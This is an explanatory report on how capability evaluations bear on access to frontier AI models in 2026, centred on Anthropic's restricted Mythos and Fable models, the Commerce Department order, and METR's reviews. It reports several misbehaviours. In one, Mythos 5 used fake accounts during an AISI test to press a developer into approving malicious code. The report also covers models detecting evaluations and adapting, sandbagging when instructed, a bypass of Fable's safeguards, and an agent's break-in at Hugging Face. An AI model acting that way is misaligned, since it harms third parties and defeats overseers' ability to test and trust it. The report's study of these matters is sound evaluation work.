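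The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model that month and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

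It was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the office computers, so the failure doesn't show how well it could attack the equipment.

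Three successes in ten attempts would be enough for many criminals if they could keep trying, but on a real network the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and spoil later ones. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

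Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version finished the company-network attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the company-network attack could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement because no model had finished that simulation before.

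AISI also found that its forecasts were too low. In November 2025, it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend. GPT-5.5 was a public model, so the restricted Mythos Preview was only slightly ahead of what anyone could buy.

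### The charge of marketing

In April, OpenAI's Sam Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that the restriction was "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb and says, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million." He also suggested that some people in technology use safety as a reason to keep AI within a small group.

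The computer scientist Cal Newport was also sceptical in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* He was responding to the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who had put aside a column on the war with Iran to write about a "stunning advance". Willison, however, called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

AISI's results are strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic invented the danger. They don't settle Altman's complaint, which was mostly about motive, because testing a model can't show why a company withheld it. A restriction can be justified and still be good publicity. Altman also had a motive to criticize Anthropic, since he runs its main rival. His joke was a little unfair too, because the partners were getting their first $100 million of usage free. Anthropic planned to charge them after that, at $25 per million input tokens (roughly, pieces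 of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The figure suggests that the partners were doing real work with the model, but it comes from the company whose claims were in doubt, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws had been fixed.

Sceptics had a stronger case if they doubted that Mythos would stay exceptional. Anthropic also predicted, on 2 June, that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 showed similar abilities even sooner, in less than four months.

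### Fable's public release

On 2 June, Anthropic also wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later, it released Fable 5 with safeguards that it called "robust enough for a general release". Testing had been going on for weeks by then, so the earlier statement may have been out of date, but a reader of both posts could fairly wonder what had changed in a week.

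In its launch post, Anthropic described Fable 5 as the most capable model it had made generally available. The payments company Stripe, which had early access, reported that Fable changed a 50-million-line program in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic selected this customer's account, but it concerns ordinary programming, which the safeguards were not meant to restrict.

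The safeguards rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When one detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Someone who tested Fable's hacking skill would therefore be testing Opus 4.8, and would underestimate Fable unless they read the notice.

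The classifiers also screen for distillation, in which a developer trains a rival model on Fable's answers. At first, Anthropic used the weaker model to answer requests flagged for this, without telling users. Researchers objected that Anthropic was misleading users and holding back open models. The Stimson Center reports that the company apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June.

Anthropic had paid outsiders to attack the cyber safeguards, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no general way to defeat them. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic acknowledged that no safeguard was likely to be perfect, and aimed to make attacks slow and expensive enough for its staff to notice them.

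### The order of 12 June

On the evening of Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordering it not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. He threatened the company with criminal charges (PYMNTS, *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*).

The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

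In the letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, as Freifeld reported for Reuters. He gave Anthropic no details. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the legal basis. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company, privately, that it now needs a licence to export something. Lutnick cited two provisions:

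- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation on exports for military intelligence use by a set list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security

The essay finds that neither fits well. The regulation concerns users from particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner, so a nurse in France lost access along with a Chinese intelligence officer. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Under the rules, releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable never receives its weights or code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

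The government's best reply is probably that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, a process called distillation. The essay answers that the same regulations exempt compiled software, even though a determined engineer can recover the original code from it. The objection is weaker for Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights directly. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

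### The dispute over what Fable had done

Both sides agreed that the underlying model was very capable, but disagreed about whether the Amazon report showed Fable doing anything dangerous that other models couldn't do.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company repeated the work with weaker models, and that several of them, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. The original report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce that demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, what the original report showed added almost no risk.

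Anthropic was defending its own product, but on 14 June, before it published those tests, more than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also argued that no frontier developer could release anything if officials recalled every model with a flaw this narrow.

The government has not published an evaluation that would let outsiders check its claims. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the decision "was based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." According to S&P Global (2026), he indicated that this kind of assessment was CAISI's job. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's June safeguards and the improved ones, and considered both extraordinarily strong.

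There is still a reasonable case for the government. A demonstration shows only the least that someone can get out of a model, and later attempts might get more. Anthropic itself expected people to find more ways around its safeguards. An official judging Fable only by what the report showed would have left it online, but what the model could do without safeguards was cause for worry. It is hard to judge models consistently by what they could do without safeguards, though, because every public model has safeguards that someone might defeat.

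In a letter of 18 June, four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the worrying capability was unique to these models. They also asked whether his department had tested all models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard, and requested answers by 26 June. These are the right questions for estimating marginal risk.

### How the models returned

That day, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that he had decided "certain trusted partners" could have access to Mythos 5. The model with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, while the one with more safeguards stayed offline. That makes sense only if the government cared more about who was using the model than about what it could do.

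The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, and staff and computing power to help test them. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it also began drafting a scale for judging how serious a way round a model's safeguards is. The scale has four criteria:

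- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find or obtain it

The first criterion is the same as marginal risk. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon report would have scored very low on it. Anthropic had just lost its best product for 19 days and has an obvious interest in a scale that makes the cause look minor. But the criterion is sound, and a government could apply it without relying on Anthropic's figures.

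### OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, also began with restricted access. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. Its strongest version, Sol, went first to trusted partners and selected organisations, and Axios noted that early access became a status symbol among AI developers. A broader release followed.

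The government made a request to OpenAI before its model was public, but gave Anthropic an order after customers had begun to rely on its model. Sol's preview resembles the screening process in the president's order of 2 June, under which developers and officials can also agree on trusted partners for early access. That process is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow it.

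Altman had said in April that OpenAI would lean towards broad releases, but with the preview the company soon imposed the kind of restriction he had mocked. The government had asked for the preview, so it doesn't show that he changed his mind.

### Arguments that did not depend on capability

Anthropic and the Commerce Department both restricted Mythos and Fable because they thought the models were powerful. The restrictions therefore don't show underestimation of AI distorting decisions about access, although this case should have been a good place to see that effect. If Anthropic was right about the Amazon report, the government overestimated how much Fable would help an attacker. Much of the rest of the dispute did not depend on what anyone believed about the models' abilities.

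One example is dependence on the United States. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the order created uncertainty among the allies that had lost access to the models. Eight days before the order, Tanabe had advised governments to secure access to foreign models through diplomacy and to consider building their own. A hospital that relies on a foreign model has this problem whether the model is mediocre or the best available, because another country's government can cut off its access.

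Some people suspected a political motive. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable before its launch and approved the release, which makes the order three days later harder to explain. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit its model, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks. Nobody has shown that the order was a punishment, though sending it in a secret letter to a single company was likely to raise suspicion.

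Commercial rivalry is an even less certain explanation. Amazon makes its own models, so it might gain if Fable went offline. But it also stood to lose, because it sells access to Claude through its cloud business and was one of the first partners in Project Glasswing. When a congresswoman asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, Kessler would not confirm or deny it, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call."

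The most widely supported objection was about procedure, and a person could share it while still thinking Fable too dangerous to release. Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was required. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

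Whitney Milam goes further in *Stealing Fire is the Easy Part*, arguing that AI's trouble with the public "isn't a failure of public understanding." Milam, who has worked on public trust for two fusion energy companies, writes that people accept fusion more readily because its developers don't decide for themselves when a reactor is safe, and outsiders can watch the process. She says people ask AI companies why they get to decide, and better benchmarks don't resolve that question.

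Her argument explains a lot about the reaction to both restrictions, since Anthropic in April and the Commerce Department in June each made a decision that nobody outside could appeal. But she is too dismissive of evidence. The June dispute was narrowly about whether other models could do what Fable had done, and a published test by a trusted body could have settled it within days. As she acknowledges, fusion also has the advantage that the public has had decades to argue about it before the stakes became real.

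### Access in December 2026

Anthropic has continued to use both names. On 1 September, it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On 6 October, it expanded a programme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, so that fewer of their requests are blocked. Anthropic released the current versions on 9 November, when its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos.

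Outside those fields, the public now has access to almost all of the models' capability. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the difference to tasks that the safeguards interrupted. Anthropic's own tests of hacking skill show that its other public models have also become dangerous enough to need safeguards.

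| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 with safeguards off | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |

Opus 5.5 is available to the public, yet without its safeguards it outscored the Mythos model that Anthropic had limited to vetted partners in September. Anthropic now mostly restricts particular abilities, and it relaxes the safeguards for approved users.

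The restrictions therefore protect less than they did in April. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro already matches Mythos 5 at hacking, so restricting Mythos 5.2 can limit access only to the hacking skill Mythos has gained since June.

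## What capability evaluations can settle about access

A published test could have settled the factual dispute over Claude Fable, but the Commerce Department would still have had to decide how much extra help for attackers to tolerate. Getting from a test to a decision on access takes several steps, and a mistake at any step can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Naming the harm and choosing the tasks

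Evaluators start by naming a harm and the person who might cause it. For example, they can test whether a model helps someone with no scientific training plan a virus experiment that would work, whereas "Is this model dangerous in biology?" is too vague to test. The person matters as much as the harm, because a model that explains the basics well could help a novice a lot without helping a weapons laboratory at all.

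Choosing which harms to test for involves no measurement, and later tests can't reveal a harm that nobody thought to name. One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. One of the argument's eight claims is that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat, which testing the threats on its list can't establish.

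Evaluators can't ethically test the harm itself, so they choose tasks that stand in for it. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI had models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory experiments. It scored the protocols out of ten for feasibility, where a score below five meant that at least one essential part was missing, and then checked some of them in a real laboratory. This is good evidence that a model can write working instructions, but it doesn't show that a novice could follow them, buy the materials or avoid attention.

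Testing one part of a job can also mislead. AISI's testers asked models to design plasmids, the small rings of DNA that genetic engineers use. The models could find the right sequences in online databases but struggled to join them in the right order. A test of the search alone would have made them look much closer to designing a whole plasmid than they were. Newer models may well be able to do both.

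### Bringing out the model's full ability

The same model can score very differently depending on the scaffold, the program built around it. On SWE-bench, a set of software tasks, AISI compared agents using a basic scaffold with agents using the best one outsiders had built. In late 2024, when the difference was largest, the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. An official who saw only the basic result would have underestimated what people could already do with the model. AISI acknowledges that its own results may generally understate the most that models can do.

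Breaking into a test network unaided shows that a model has that ability, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have testers who didn't find the right prompts and tools. Failures are therefore weaker evidence than successes, which makes it hard to show by testing that a model is safe.

Testers can reduce this problem by giving a model everything an attacker would have, but that has its own dangers. AISI gave agents internet access in its hacking tests to match what an attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during an AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code.

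AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs as they happened, and it could resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI was right to take these precautions, but a criminal's agent would have unrestricted internet access, so future results may slightly understate what such an agent could do.

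### Comparing the model with existing tools

A high score matters for access only if the model adds to what people can already do, which is the question of marginal risk. The most direct way to find out is an uplift trial, in which researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups, give one group the model, and compare how many in each succeed.

AISI ran such a comparison with non-experts who wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But because the comparison group had no AI, the result can't show how much a new model would add to the chatbots that everyone has now.

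A hypothetical trial shows how easily people can misread a weaker result. It has two groups of 50 people, and the comparison group may use the internet and any public model. Five people succeed in that group, and ten succeed in the group with the new model.

difference = 10/50 − 5/50 = 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points

standard error = √(0.1 × 0.9/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 7.1 points

95% interval = 10 ± 1.96 × 7.1, or about −4 to +24 points

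The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. The best estimate is that the model doubles the success rate, but the data are compatible with anything from no help to an increase from 10% to 34%. The developer could accurately announce that a trial had found no significant uplift, and many readers would conclude that the model was safe, although the trial did not show that.

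The trial was too small. If the model really raised success from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size would produce a significant result only about three times in ten. Researchers would need roughly 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

| People in each group | Succeed without the model | Succeed with it | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 10 | +10 points | −4 to +24 |
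| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −12 to +12 |
| 200 | 20 | 40 | +10 points | +3 to +17 |
| 300 | 30 | 30 | 0 | −5 to +5 |

Even when the two small groups do equally well, the trial can't rule out an increase of 10 points. To show that a model is safe enough, researchers have to decide in advance the largest increase they would accept, then check that the top of the confidence interval is below it. If the limit is 5 points, a trial with 300 people in each group and identical results would only just pass. The developer may have a stronger model by the time researchers have recruited 600 volunteers.

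A significant result wouldn't settle the decision either, since writing a good plan is only one of the things an attacker has to do.

Companies act on such trials. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave concerning results in biology uplift trials as one reason for the company's strong safeguards. He also cited attempts at misuse that Anthropic had blocked. Anthropic still released the models but restricted the dangerous ability, so the safety of the release depends on the safeguards.

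### Testing safeguards and retrained weights

Experts test safeguards by trying to get around them and recording how long it takes. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the effort this required for two models released six months apart. According to the UK government, the time needed to find a general way around the safeguards rose from minutes to several hours. AISI also found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

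A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to break will stop a bored teenager but hardly slow an intelligence agency. The number of hours is also little help in predicting what happens after one expert posts the method online. A failed attack on a safeguard has the same weakness as a failed hacking test, because testers may miss a way through that someone else soon finds, as happened with Fable.

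For open-weight models, evaluators should test a version retrained to do harm, as Tse and colleagues recommend. OpenAI researchers did this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), retraining gpt-oss-120b to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had already released.

That was good evidence about the worst that one skilled team could do with the methods of August 2025. It can't cover better training methods or scaffolds that someone invents after the weights are public.

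### Tests that are too easy or too familiar

Tests can no longer distinguish between the strongest models once those models pass nearly every task, as has happened with FrontierMath and METR's software tasks. A developer that called a model safe because it failed a test can't make the same argument for the next model once that model passes. But passing doesn't prove that the new model is dangerous, because the test may have been easier than the real-world task.

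Measuring high reliability is harder still. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a time horizon at 99% success would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks had wrong answer keys, no model could score above 98%, so every model's measured 99% time horizon would be zero.

Other flaws make models look more capable than they are, so someone who trusts these scores completely could overestimate AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 64 of the tasks in the collection METR draws on, about 34%, have public solutions, which models have almost certainly seen in training. It is unclear how many of the 64 were among the 97 tasks in METR's benchmark. METR adds in its note that developers can train a model on any task a program can grade, so models may do better on such tasks than on messier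 real work.

### Models that suspect they are being tested

In UK test results published with AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation gives a model the chance to misbehave and records whether it does. The model may have considered this possibility without believing it, and even belief wouldn't prove that it changed its behaviour. Still, good conduct in a test is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere if the model suspects it is being watched.

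OpenAI has seen the same pattern. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that, besides running fixed tests, the company monitors models during training and internal use and uses other AI agents to look for misbehaviour. Monitoring real use shows how a model behaves when it is doing real work, but it can only catch problems that have already started.

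A model's suspicion that it is being tested is less of a problem for capability tests than for alignment tests, because a model that tries harder gives a better measure of its ability. The danger is sandbagging, when a model does worse on purpose. In its December 2025 report, AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but it had no evidence that any did so spontaneously. That finding is reassuring but a year old. If sandbagging became common, tests would understate abilities that officials need to know about.

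The same evaluation results can also support two explanations. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they detected that they were being evaluated. Only improved training would be a reason to expect better behavior outside the evaluation.

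Testers can use realistic data and tool responses to make an evaluation harder for a model to recognise. Live systems would be the most realistic setting, but AISI's agents caused trouble on them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so its work is a good guide to what an outside evaluator can add. In its August report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR responded on 20 October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

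Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An argument that rests on limited capability gets weaker as models become more capable, and people who underestimate the models will find it more convincing than they should.

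Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read everything Anthropic had published would therefore have been too confident in its monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process.

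The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from the internal report. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive.

METR used far more of Anthropic's private data for its next two documents, both published on 5 November, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other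 AI developers."

That could be a safety reason as well as a commercial one, if a faster race is more dangerous. Outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

In the other document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low and also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

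*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic said in public and in private. The public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording fairly reflected the central estimate but left out how close it was to two and how uncertain it was. When an estimate is close to a threshold, a tiny difference in measurement can decide whether it triggers an alarm.

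Some critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR itself disclosed the ties, including that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but it's hard to see the October review as a favour to Anthropic.

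Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible along with the verdict, so that outside scientists can judge the company and the evaluator. This would help with both problems. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own view. She also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. By her standard, the November assessment gave the public too little evidence, though Anthropic made the redactions.

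Review can still improve what a company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, and its updated review anticipated that the company would revise the public version.

### Reporting results to non-specialists

Few people will read a technical evaluation, and summaries are easy to misread. Each correction in the table takes only a few words.

| Reported result | Likely misreading | What to add |
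|---|---|---|
| "60% better than experts" | The model is nearly always right | Both scores |
| "4.7 times the odds" | People are 4.7 times as likely to succeed | Both success rates |
| "A 12-hour time horizon" | The model can take over any 12-hour job | The kind of task, the 50% success rate and the interval |
| "No significant uplift" | The model gives no help | The interval |
| A successful demonstration | It works every time | The number of attempts |

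Comparisons with human experts are easy to grasp, but the percentages are easy to misread. AISI reported that models beat people with PhDs by up to 60% on open-ended biology questions. That figure is relative to the experts' score of 38%, so the best model scored roughly 61%. This is impressive, but the model still missed full marks on about four questions in ten.

Odds are easier to misread, because most people take them for probabilities. If 10% of the comparison group succeed, multiplying their odds by 4.7 raises the success rate to about 34%, which is 3.4 times as high. If 50% succeed, the rate rises to about 82%, or 1.6 times as high. AISI's summary gives the odds ratio without the two success rates, so a reader can't tell how many more people succeeded.

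Task length seems to be the most misread measure. A main contributor to METR's original time-horizon paper wrote the January note because he often saw people overstate the measure's precision and draw conclusions the evidence didn't support. He was drawing on his own experience, not a survey, but the mistakes he lists are specific. People assume they can hand a model any task shorter than its time horizon, when some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. They also apply results from software tasks to every other kind of work, although METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. He puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

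Reports of real incidents are as vivid as demonstrations, but they describe events that were not staged. METR's president told a Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*; Painter, 2026). The hearing followed an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face. An incident proves that something can happen, but estimating how often it happens also requires a count of the runs without incidents.

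Plain summaries reach more people. The UK government published its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) alongside AISI's report to set out what frontier AI could and couldn't do. Free Systems' *Model Cards* goes further, turning developers' long technical documents into 28 trading cards. The card for GPT-6 Astra has a capability score of 99, which looks nearly perfect, but according to the text below it, the model's business-process tests "still leave substantial work unfinished."

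A reader who remembers only the 99 will overestimate Astra. Studies by Vafa and colleagues and by Dreyfuss and Raux found that people tend to judge one ability from another, and a single overall score encourages this. A better card would list a few tasks the model can do, a few it can't, and the date of the test.

### Findings too dangerous to publish

Research on cryptography in late 2026 produced some findings that outsiders could check and others that the companies kept secret because of the danger.

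On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, which included a new attack. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack did not break the main US standards but expected it to improve. The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards. Anyone who wondered whether Anthropic was exaggerating could read the papers or rely on the judgment of people who had read them.

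The other discoveries remain secret. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that they concern cryptography now in use and led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer systems, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses they found. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

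*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced no pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

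Nobody in this dispute thinks the models are weak. They disagree about how long secrecy can last, much as people do about restricted models.

The secrecy makes it very hard for everyone else to judge how capable the models are. Some people suspected that the claims about Mythos were advertising. The best answer to such suspicions is that agencies with nothing to sell have taken the findings seriously. That is real evidence, but it doesn't show how much of the work the AI did or how hard the problem was.

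For an ordinary software flaw, Anthropic could publish a hash of its report and release the details once the flaw is fixed. Replacing cryptography in banks, phones and government systems takes much longer, so the evidence could stay secret for years. Meanwhile, the companies could let a panel like the one that assessed the lattice papers examine the work. They could then publish the panel members' names, the panel's judgement of the severity, and a date for reviewing whether to keep the work secret.

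### Three proposals before Congress

Three major proposals from members of the US Congress would give evaluations a formal role in decisions on access, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

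| Proposal | What is distinctive about it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and the government can require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

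These legal differences matter when a trial's result is unclear. Suppose the regulator has only the result of the invented uplift trial, with its interval from −4 to +24 points. If the government has to find a reason to block a model, the model probably stays on sale while someone runs a bigger trial. If the developer needs approval first, as under the MONITOR Act, the same result could keep the model off the market until the bigger trial is finished.

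Approval before release would matter most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. Blocking a closed model after release works reasonably well, as Fable's 19 days offline showed.

The revised FRONTIER Act would probably leave a lot to the regulator's discretion, since the regulator could block dangerous models without binding standards for which test results count as dangerous. That would make the rules easier to update as tests saturate, but also easier to misuse. The Fable order has already shown how companies react when officials don't explain what evidence they relied on.

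The SAFE AI draft comes closest to solving the problem of withheld evidence. Evaluators inside a company could see unreleased models and unredacted reports. They would answer to the government, and this meets one of Gyges's objections to METR. The public would still depend on what the government chose to publish. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 were 15 months apart, so rules written around today's tests could be out of date before they applied.

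The companies being evaluated are also trying to shape the rules. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have replaced so much state law.

### Judgements that tests cannot supply

The British government stressed that AISI's report was not meant to make policy recommendations. That was sensible, because even a perfect set of tests would not settle the decision about access.

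Let q be the chance that releasing a model leads to serious harm, H the size of that harm, and B the good that people lose if the model stays restricted. Restricting it is worthwhile when

q × H > B

Tests mostly help to estimate q. Suppose two officials read the same evaluations and agree that q is 10%. One thinks the harm would be five times as large as the lost benefits, so q × H is half of B and she favours release. The other thinks it would be 20 times as large, so q × H is twice B and he favours restriction. More testing won't make them agree on access unless it raises their estimate of q above 20% or lowers it below 5%.

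The total of benefits and harms also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Researchers and small companies get much of the benefit from a public model, while the victims of an attack carried out with it may never have used it. An official has to decide whether getting a cure a year earlier can make up for a hospital losing its records, and whether people in other countries count as much as her own voters.

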